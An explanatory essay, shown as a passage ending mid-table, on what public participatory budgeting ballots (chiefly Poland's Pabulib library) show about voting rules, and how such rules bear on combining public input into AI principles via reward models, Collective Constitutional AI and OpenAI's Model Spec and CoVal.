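# What participatory budgeting records show about combining public preferences for AI

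## Participatory budgeting and the records it leaves

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget, usually that of a city or district. The projects include parks, cycle paths, road repairs and sports classes. Many cities publish the ballots afterwards, without the voters' names. Anyone can then count them in a different way and see which projects would have won.

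Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volic, 2026) dates it to 1989 and mentions research that links it to better sanitation and lower infant mortality there. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) dates it to 1988. The practice has since spread around the world, and *Participatory budgeting* (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, presents it as a promising remedy for falling trust in democratic institutions.

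### From proposal to delivery

Residents submit proposals. The city screens them, puts the admitted projects to a vote, counts the ballots, and builds or buys the winning projects.

Poland has written much of this into law, in section 5a of its *Act of March 8, 1990 on Municipal Self-Government*. A city may require proposers to collect signatures from up to 0.1% of residents in the area concerned. It must set rules for judging whether proposals are legal and technically feasible, and it must provide a way to appeal refusals. The council must include the winning projects in its budget and may not drop or substantially alter them. Some software splits the screening into more stages. *Participatory budgeting 2026*, on the demonstration site of the participation platform Consul Democracy, has separate phases for reviewing proposals, selecting among them, valuing them and publishing their prices,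 all before voting opens.

The number of projects can fall sharply between the first stage and the last. Kraków funded 163 of 1,100 proposals in 2024, at a cost of 46 million złoty (€10.8 million), according to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025). Delivery can also take years. In 2019, a resident proposed turning a run-down car park in Kraków into a public garden, which opened around 2023 as Wisława Szymborska Park.

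### Why Poland supplies most of the data

Poland adopted participatory budgeting fairly late, then made it compulsory for cities with county rights. A fund for villages started in 2009, and the seaside town of Sopot ran the first city scheme in 2011. According to MacRae, the number of towns and cities with a scheme grew from 35 in 2014 to 320 in 2019. In 2018 parliament amended the law to require every city with county rights to hold a budget vote each year on at least 0.5% of its expenditure. Democracy Technologies, a news site on digital participation, counts 66 such cities, most of which already had a scheme when the requirement took effect. More than half of all the schemes in Europe are now Polish. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) report in *Participatory Budgeting* that Polish cities spent 627.5 million złoty this way in 2021.

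These sums are still small next to a whole city budget, generally under 2% of it in Poland and 2 to 10% in Brazil. Sześciło's *Participatory Budgeting in Poland* studied nine municipalities and described the Polish model as a quasi-referendum, in which residents decide directly but only on a minor part of the budget, and without public deliberation on strategy. That is a criticism of the model as local democracy, but it is somewhat convenient for studying counting rules, because ballots record most of a process that consists mainly of a vote and would record much less of one built around long neighbourhood meetings.

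### Projects, ballots and rules

Faliszewski and colleagues define a budget vote by a set of projects $P$, a set of voters $N$, a budget $b$, and a cost for each project. A project is a proposal that has passed screening. Its cost is what the city expects to pay for it, and the budget is the most that the winning projects may cost in total.

A ballot is one voter's input. In the mathematics, voter $i$ gives each project $p$ a score $s_i(p)$. If every score is 0 or 1, the voter is simply approving some projects and passing over the rest. An aggregation rule is the procedure that takes all the ballots and returns a set $W$ of projects to fund, subject to

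$$\sum_{p \in W} \text{cost}(p) \le b.$$

Most cities use some version of a greedy rule, which funds projects one by one, starting with the one that got the most votes, until the money runs out.

Cities differ more in what they have voters do. There are four main ballot formats:

- Approve: the voter marks the projects they support, usually up to a limit (in Warsaw, 15 local and 10 citywide projects).
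- Rank: the voter puts a few projects in order of preference.
- Distribute points: the voter spreads a fixed number of points over the projects (ten in Częstochowa).
- Fill a budget: the voter picks any number of projects whose total cost fits within the budget, which researchers call knapsack voting.

Ballots of the same format can also have different limits. A voter in Wrocław can choose only one local project and one citywide project, which makes an approval ballot there very different from one in Warsaw. Kraków has stricter rules for points than Częstochowa, and each voter there must give three, two and one points to three different projects.

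Each format also loses something. Flanigan and Volic point out that approval ballots are simple but can hide which projects a voter would give up to pay for others. In Gelauff and Goel's example, a voter who approves of both a new playground for $100,000 and repairs to two old ones for $50,000 each cannot show which they would rather have for the same money. A knapsack ballot forces that choice when the budget can't cover everything the voter wants.

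### Pabulib and the sample record

Most of the public ballots are in Pabulib, the Participatory Budgeting Library, which Dariusz Stolicki, Stanisław Szufa and Nimrod Talmon founded in 2020. A Polish association, Nauka dla Demokracji ("Science for Democracy"), has overseen it since 2025. The library stores each election as a plain text file with three parts. META holds general facts, such as the country, the budget, the ballot format and the rule the city used. PROJECTS lists every project on the ballot with its cost, and sometimes a category or a target group such as seniors. VOTES has one line per ballot. The current format allows four types of vote: approval, ordinal (a ranking), cumulative (points from a fixed total) and scoring (a free score for each project). The library files knapsack ballots as approval ballots with a cap on total cost.

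*Pabulib* (Stolicki, Szufa and Talmon, 2020) illustrates the format with a complete record of a toy vote in the town of Wieliczka. The budget is 2,500, and the five projects together cost 5,000. Each of the ten voters may approve one to three projects. The project numbers skip 3 and 6.

| Project | Cost | Category | Approved by voters | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | culture, education | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 4 |
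| 2 | 800 | sport | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,400 | culture | 1, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | health, sport | 3, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 1,200 | education | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |

The original file goes voter by voter and adds each person's age and sex. Arranged that way, the ten ballots look like this:

| Voter | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 4 | Project 5 | Project 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (woman, 34) | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
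| 2 (man, 51) | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| 3 (man, 23) | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 4 (woman, 19) | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| 5 (woman, 62) | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
| 6 (man, 54) | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| 7 (man, 49) | – | – | – | yes | – |
| 8 (woman, 27) | – | – | yes | – | – |
| 9 (woman, 39) | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 10 (man, 44) | – | – | yes | yes | – |

Real records look the same but are longer. Pabulib's file for Warsaw's 2023 citywide vote has 78,904 ballots, 138 projects and a budget of about 30.3 million złoty. Voters could approve up to ten projects and on average approved just over eight.

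### How much data there is, and from where

The library has grown quickly since 2023, when Faliszewski and colleagues described it as holding a little over 650 budget votes. A 2026 Pabulib post lists 1,987 files from 30 cities, with 37,522 projects and 8,483,967 vote records, and a later count gives 2,015 files. Pabulib also lists 73 publications that cite the 2023 paper, so a good deal of research on budget voting now relies on this one collection.

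Those totals overstate how much independent evidence there is. Polish cities usually split the money into pools, one for the whole city and one for each district, and a 2022 amendment to the Act also lets them split it by project size. Each pool has its own file. Bydgoszcz's 2025 vote alone produced 59 files, and Pabulib's *Blog* (2026) reports adding 261 files from Gdynia in a single update. A resident who votes in both a district pool and a citywide pool appears in two files, and in more if they vote again the next year. The 8.5 million vote records therefore come from far fewer people.

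Some files are no use for testing a rule. Pabulib's *Ruda Śląska, Rybnik, and a few filter improvements* mentions that 18 of Rybnik's 27 district files contain a single project. In the batch that brought the library to 1,987 files, 35 of the 201 new files had a budget that covered every project, so any sensible rule would fund every project.

Poland dominates the collection, and within Poland, Warsaw has an outsized share of the large approval votes. Amsterdam supplies about 40 files, and others come from Budapest, Toulouse and the Dutch town of Assen. At least 24 files, used in *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, who did not stand to benefit from the projects. Researchers who want to follow the same city over time have even less to choose from. For *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*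 (2025), Zambrano, Contet and colleagues looked for cities with several years of votes in one ballot format and settled on Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw.

Of the 2,015 files, 1,054 are approval votes with recorded winners, the only kind that Pabulib's analysis page currently handles. The rest use another format or have no recorded winners. Researchers sometimes convert one format into another to get a larger sample. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) did this for Toulouse's 2019 vote, in which each voter had seven points to distribute, by treating any positive number of points as an approval. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it discards information about how strongly voters supported each project.

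The other large source is an online voting platform that a team at Stanford University has run since 2014, mostly for local governments and foundations in the United States. More than 150 budget processes have used it. Gelauff and Goel published anonymised ballots from 124 of these votes: 79 with approval ballots, 32 with knapsack ballots and 13 with rankings. (The data set's own page lists 21 knapsack votes, but only the paper's figure adds up to 124.) The Stanford data cover formats that are scarce in Pabulib. In some votes, people also filled in a second ballot in a different format, for research only, so researchers can compare the same person's answers across formats. The team cleaned the data heavily to protect privacy, so the totals may differ from the official ones.

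Cities publish their own data, often as totals. *Voting results of participatory budgeting in Helsinki*, from the open data service Helsinki Region Infoshare, gives vote totals for each proposal, the number of voters by age group, gender and area, and turnout by postal code. Totals are enough to repeat a greedy count, but a rule that depends on which projects the same people supported requires the individual ballots.

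### What a record leaves out

The largest omission from a Pabulib file is the preferences of residents who did not vote. Some voters are missing too. According to Pabulib's notes on its files, the 2024 Budapest record contains only online ballots, although about 10% of votes were on paper. In Józsefváros, a district of the same city, about half were on paper. The official winners listed in such a file may therefore differ from the projects its ballots would elect.

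The records also leave out proposals that failed screening, since PROJECTS lists only what reached the ballot. If officials turned down a type of project that many residents wanted, a recount would not reveal it. There is also no standard field for voters' reasons. A parent, a teacher and someone who dislikes the car park next door might all vote for a school garden, and their votes for it would look the same.

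Age and sex are optional fields, and many files lack them, partly because of privacy law. Pabulib also asks contributors to remove anything that could identify a voter. On the Stanford platform, cities often ran a separate demographic survey, but nobody can link the answers to the votes. Recorded ages need careful interpretation, since they start at zero in 188 Pabulib files, most likely because parents voted on behalf of small children.

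The library's maintainers also corrected some files and made assumptions about others. One proposer wrote a cost of 325 instead of 325,000, and the project was withdrawn after the vote. The maintainers gave it an artificial cost of 999,999,999 so that no recount would fund it. In 21 files they removed some of the choices on the ballots, about 1.9% across the city, because the raw data did not match the official results. For 100 files they do not know which rule the city used and assume it was a greedy one. None of this looks large enough to change the result of a comparison across hundreds of votes, but it could matter in a close contest between two projects in one district.

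Despite these gaps, the records are unusual in containing millions of choices by people who stood to get, or not get, what they voted for, and researchers can easily apply any rule for combining votes to them. Some AI developers have begun to ask many people how an AI system should behave. The answers conflict, and somebody has to combine them into a single set of instructions. The rule they choose determines whose views count and how much. Nobody appears to have used budget records to choose such a rule, so their relevance to AI is an inference. Principles for an AI system also have no prices, unlike budget projects, and it is an open question how much of what researchers learn from budget votes still holds without them.

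## How public input on AI behaviour is collected and combined

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. That alone does not make it answer questions helpfully or refuse to assist with a crime, so developers train it further on human judgements about how it should behave. These judgements are either written principles or choices between sample answers.

### Comparisons and written principles

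Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's choices between answers to train a language model. The developer has the model write two or more answers to a prompt and asks a person which is better. Many such choices are used to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats disagreement between people as noise around a single right answer.

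Constitutional AI, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model using a list of written principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The model writes an answer, then repeatedly receives a principle from the list and revises the answer to fit it. The revised answers become training examples. Another model then reads pairs of answers alongside the principles, and its estimates of which answer is better are used to train a reward model. The method still relies on comparisons, but a model makes them, and people influence the result through the wording of the principles.

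Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for its model, Claude, and credits contributions from people inside and outside Anthropic and from several Claude models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. It contains hard rules that users cannot override and defaults that apply unless someone asks for something else. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public comments have led to many changes, but the people who approve the text do not have to follow them.

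### The voting rule inside a reward model

A city that counts budget ballots has to write down its aggregation rule. A developer that pools comparisons to train a reward model also applies a rule, usually without having chosen it. The standard technique is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

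Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem about the result: under ideal conditions, the scores rank the answers to a prompt exactly by their Borda scores. The Borda score, which takes its name from the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $D$ is the distribution from which the developer draws answers for comparison. In words, it is the chance that a random person prefers $y$ to a random alternative.

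The theorem needs two conditions. The developer must know the true share for every pair of answers, as if it had unlimited comparisons, and the reward model must be free to give each answer any score, regardless of what it gives the others. The proof is then short. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score no longer improves the fit, which works out to

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

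The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their town should build a bypass. A direct answer takes a side, a balanced answer sets out both sides, and a refusal declines to comment. Of 100 people, 60 rank the direct answer first, the balanced answer second and the refusal third. The other 40 rank the balanced answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer third. The table shows the share of people who prefer each answer to each of the others, and the average of those shares, which is the Borda score if the developer compares all pairs equally often. It also shows the rewards that the Bradley–Terry model would fit, with the refusal set to zero.

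| Answer | Over direct | Over balanced | Over refusal | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

The balanced answer gets the highest reward, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer the direct one. Under the fitted rewards, about 58% of people would prefer the balanced answer, but only 40% do. The balanced answer wins because nobody ranks it last. Borda counting generally favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot that serves everybody, though Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda counting favours bland answers.

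The result depends heavily on which other answers happen to be on the list, which is harder to defend. Nobody ranks the refusal first, yet without it the direct answer wins 60 to 40. If the developer adds three paraphrases of the direct answer, and people have no consistent favourite among the four versions, the direct answer's Borda score falls to 0.54 and the balanced answer's to 0.52, so the direct answer wins. Language models produce paraphrases very easily, and the number that end up in the data is weak evidence of what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide when two answers count as similar.

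A routine data-cleaning step can also change which answer wins. Many developers collect several judgements on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the bypass example, the direct answer wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

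Training the language model then magnifies any gap between the reward model's scores. In the idealised case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the developer favours high rewards. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the model gives the balanced answer 51% of the time and the direct one 38%. At $\beta = 5$, the figures are 82% and 18%, and the model almost never refuses.

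Real reward models meet neither of the theorem's conditions. They learn from a sparse sample of comparisons, and because one set of parameters produces all the scores, changing one score changes others. As a result, a trained model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers it. Halpern and colleagues report a proof of this for reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, though the proof doesn't establish how common such cases are. The Borda result therefore describes what pooled comparisons tend towards, and any particular commercial model may depart from it.

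Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly into two groups with strong opposing preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person would be enough to tell the two populations apart.

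### A constitution put together by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-documented attempt to let the public write an AI system's principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

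Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The public wrote most of the options, but the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. Cities screen budget proposals for feasibility in much the same way.

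To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. The score of a statement $s$ multiplies together the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other support scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. This is close to a greedy rule for a city budget, with a limit on ideas instead of money. They chose 95 only because Anthropic's own constitution had 95 ideas at the time, and they wanted the two lists to be of similar length so that their training method would work equally well on both.

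*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right. The formula ignores the size of the groups. Suppose one group makes up 90% of participants and 95% of its members agree with a statement, while only half of the other group does. Overall support is above 90%, but the score is 0.475 and the statement fails. A minority that Polis recognises as a group can therefore block a principle, but it can't get one adopted by itself. A principle that matters a lot to one group and little to everyone else fails, however large that group is. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group can't block a principle either. Other researchers have since designed methods that aim to give each group a proportional share of the chosen statements.

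After merging similar statements, the organisers had 75 principles to compare with Anthropic's 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the concepts appeared in both lists. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often said what the AI should do than what it shouldn't.

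Huang and colleagues then trained two models the same way, one on each constitution. They scored about the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harmlessness, which favoured the model trained on Anthropic's principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, religion and disability.

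On a test of political opinions, however, the public's model matched the views of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. If so, the result was arguably a success, because participants had asked for an impartial assistant, not one that shared their views. It also shows why it is hard to check whether a model follows public input. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model kept to its constitution.

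The exercise did not oblige Anthropic to use the principles in its products. Its constitution is also a different kind of document now. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a long text that explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them. Votes on one-line statements could inform such a text, but would hardly be enough to write one.

### Rankings and ratings at OpenAI

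In its main public exercise, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge answers and compared their judgements with existing principles. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on topics where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, including three per prompt meant to represent different opinions about the ideal response.

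To check whether participants' rankings fitted the Model Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average could mean that most people disagree with a few rules or that a minority disagrees with many. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec, which might have raised the agreement rate.

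Two approaches turned these disagreements into new text, and neither used a voting rule. In the first, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed.

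OpenAI made the final decisions through internal review. It adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It treated some proposals as clarifications of what the Spec already meant and others as changes of principle, and it was less willing to change the rules with the highest authority. It never asked participants whether they agreed with the final wording. A Polish city council, by contrast, must fund the projects that win its budget vote.

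OpenAI has an argument for keeping the decision for itself. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that looks harmless in a single conversation might enable political manipulation on a mass scale. That is a good reason to add expert review, but leaving the decision with OpenAI also lets the company choose when the public's view counts.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also published a second kind of ballot, in which participants rated criteria for an answer from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria and could add and rate their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary and another is to include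 the relevant Islamic context.

The full version of CoVal keeps such conflicts. To score an answer, it takes each criterion that the answer meets, multiplies the average rating $\bar r_k$ by the fourth root of the number of raters $n_k$, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{met}} \bar r_k \, n_k^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable score}}.$$

The fourth root makes numbers count for surprisingly little. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 on average contributes 8 × 2 = 16. Participants did not see each other's additions, so each of those has just one rater, and if that person gives it a 10, it contributes 10. One enthusiast thus has more than 60% of the weight of 16 people who strongly agree. Averaging has a different drawback. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about. The ballot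 records how strongly people feel, but the counting rule then discards the cases in which they feel strongly in opposite directions. (Inclusive.AI, a project in which people vote with tokens, records strength of support in another way.)

For each prompt, the core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't contradict each other. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

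They tested both versions on new answers to 140 prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs. Averaging smooths out individual disagreement, so a score can represent a crowd fairly well and still be wrong about many of its members. OpenAI released CoVal as a research tool and did not commit to following the criteria.

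Newer exercises have reached far more people but asked them for less specific guidance. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears and found that 64% feared job losses from AI. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions another survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. A company can learn from answers like these what worries people, but no rule connects them to a particular instruction for a model. Some smaller projects give participants a more direct role. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* describes six universities that let students help make rules for governing AI, though not training instructions for a model.

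### Should social choice theory guide these decisions?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Developers already decide whom to ask, what to ask, and how to combine the answers, and they can use the theory to work out what follows from each option. Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach to lead to fairer systems, fewer overlooked mistakes, and wider public acceptance, but they offer no experiment to support these predictions.

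Their strongest evidence that the rule matters is a small example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda counting gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the results of every head-to-head contest. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

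All three methods are defensible, and more data would not settle which is right. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless it copies one person's ranking. A developer therefore has to decide which conditions to give up.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers explicitly choose the rule for combining people's preferences. Several people could rank the same set of answers, and the rule would combine their rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a model could predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the rule could combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the population. This could correct for a group that is overrepresented among the annotators, but it replaces people's actual judgements with predictions.

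Critics doubt that preferences are the right thing to combine. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, argue that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal the principle behind it. In one of their examples, a user writes a sentence containing nonsense words, and both answers politely ask what it means. An annotator prefers the longer answer, explaining in writing that the shorter one sounded dismissive. From the choice alone, one might have concluded that people like detail. Comparisons also provide little information about behaviour that a model already avoids, because the bad answers rarely come up. Bell and colleagues therefore used people's stated reasons and values to build a constitution, and survey participants preferred it to one inferred from choices alone. This is a good argument for collecting better input, but the method still needs a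 rule for combining it, because it has to group the principles, score them, and keep some of them.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, raise the more fundamental objection that no collective will exists before somebody measures it. What people want depends partly on how the question is put, and each method of combining answers produces its own picture of the public. They think these pictures can help people find common ground and reconsider their views, but would be dangerous to treat as binding. Conitzer and colleagues partly share this worry. They ask whether people have "true" values behind their inconsistent answers, and whether somebody could use the search for such values as an excuse to remove inconvenient feedback.

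If Revel and Pénigaud are right, no one can claim that a rule for combining preferences has discovered what the public wants. But a developer still has to train the model on something, and pooling comparisons instead of holding a vote produces something close to a Borda count anyway. The objection is therefore stronger against presenting any result as the people's will than against choosing the rule openly. The objection also leaves the final decision with the developer, who already holds the power.

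Disagreement can be recorded instead of forced into a single result. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would contain a main version and one or more minority versions, all with the same standing, and a record of who supported each and why, so anyone could see if the same group kept ending up in the minority. The paper also proposes that every public exercise state plainly whether it consults people or gives them binding power. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the proposal only in a computer simulation. It also leaves open what a model should do when a user's question falls under a contested provision. Someone would have to decide whether the model should present several views, follow the main version by default, or refer the matter to a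 human.

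## Rules that turn ballots into a funded list

A city council has to either pay for a playground or not, whereas an AI constitution might mark a principle as contested and leave it open. Every project the council funds leaves less money for the others. The rules for choosing among projects differ mainly in how they measure what a voter gains from a funded project and whether they account for what that voter has already received.

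### Two measures of benefit

Ballots show which projects people support but say little about how much good each one would do them, so a rule has to assume something. Faliszewski and colleagues work with two assumptions. Score utility adds up the scores a voter gave to the funded projects. Cost utility does the same but multiplies each score by the project's cost:

$$u_i^{\text{score}}(W)=\sum_{p\in W}s_i(p),\qquad u_i^{\text{cost}}(W)=\sum_{p\in W}\text{cost}(p)\cdot s_i(p).$$

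On approval ballots, score utility is the number of funded projects that the voter supported, and cost utility is the money spent on them.

Score utility and cost utility can give opposite answers about who is better off. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) mentions a 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris that funded a €560,000 refurbishment of a sports facility and €3,000 of materials for a school to build a board game. Suppose one resident supported only the sports facility, and another supported the board game and another funded project that also cost €3,000. The second resident is twice as well off by score utility, which here counts the funded projects each resident supported, but the first is more than 90 times as well off by cost utility, which adds up what those projects cost.

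Neither measure is very believable. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, argues that a cheap project and an expensive one probably don't give the same satisfaction, but that satisfaction probably doesn't rise exactly in line with cost either. Some researchers use the square root of the cost instead, which would make the sports facility worth about 14 board games. Most work still uses one of the two simple measures, and the choice between them matters a lot.

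### The greedy rule

The greedy rule ranks projects by total utility per unit of cost, $\sum_i u_i(p)/\text{cost}(p)$, then goes down the list and funds every project that still fits within the budget. With cost utility, the cost cancels out and the rule ranks projects by number of votes, while with score utility it ranks them by votes per unit of cost.

Cities usually choose the plain vote count. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest reading this as a "revealed preference" for cost utility, but a city may just have picked the count that is easiest to explain.

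In the sample record from Wieliczka, ten voters have a budget of 2,500. Greedy by votes first funds project 4, which has six votes and costs 1,400, and then project 5, which has five votes and costs 1,000. The remaining 100 is left unspent. Voters 2 and 6 supported neither of the funded projects.

Greedy by votes per cost starts instead with project 1, which has 6.7 votes per 1,000 of cost. Projects 2 and 5 have 5.0 each, project 4 has 4.3 and project 7 has 2.5. The rule funds projects 1, 2 and 5, again for 2,400 in total. Project 4 is the most popular on the ballot but isn't funded, so voter 8, who supported only that project, gets nothing.

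Both versions of the greedy rule are fast, but they don't always find the list with the highest total utility. Finding that list is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. Adding one more project to the greedy rule's list would always bring the total up to the maximum or beyond. In the sample, each version happens to reach the maximum for its own measure. Projects 4 and 5 give a total cost utility of 13,400 and a total score utility of 11, while projects 1, 2 and 5 give 10,600 and 13. Voter 1 gets 1,400 worth of supported projects from either list, but this comes from one project in the first list and two in the second.

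### The Method of Equal Shares

Neither version of the greedy rule considers who supports a project. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) illustrates the problem with a town of four districts, which have 10,000, 9,900, 9,800 and 9,700 residents. Everyone votes for all the projects in their own district and no others, and each district's projects cost more than the whole budget. The largest district's projects get 10,000 votes each, so that district gets all the money with about a quarter of the voters.

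The Method of Equal Shares avoids this by giving every voter an equal part of the budget, which they can spend only on projects they support. The money is virtual, and the rule does the spending on the voters' behalf:

1. Each voter $i$ starts with a share $b_i = b/n$, where $n$ is the number of voters.
2. For each unfunded project $p$, the rule looks for a price $\alpha$ per unit of utility at which the supporters can pay the exact cost. Anyone who can't afford their part pays whatever they have left:

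$$\sum_{i\in N}\min\big(b_i,\ \alpha\,u_i(p)\big)=\text{cost}(p).$$

3. The rule funds the project with the lowest $\alpha$ and deducts each supporter's payment from their share.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no project's supporters have enough money left between them.

With cost utility, a project with $k$ supporters who can all pay an equal share of its cost has $\alpha = 1/k$. The rule therefore begins like greedy by votes, except that it skips any project whose supporters can't afford it. With score utility, $\alpha$ is the cost per supporter, so the rule begins like greedy by votes per cost. In later rounds, voters who have already paid for something have less to spend, so their support counts for less.

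Each voter in the sample starts with 250. The table uses the cost-utility version. Its last column shows how large each voter's starting share would have to be for a project's supporters to afford it right after project 4 is bought.

| Project | Cost | Supporters' money at the start | $\alpha$ | Supporters' money after project 4 | Starting share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1,000 | 1/4 | 533.33 | 266.67 |
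| 2 | 800 | 1,000 | 1/4 | 300.00 | 375.00 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1/6 | – | – |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1/5 | 550.00 | 340.00 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 750 | none | 516.67 | 477.78 |

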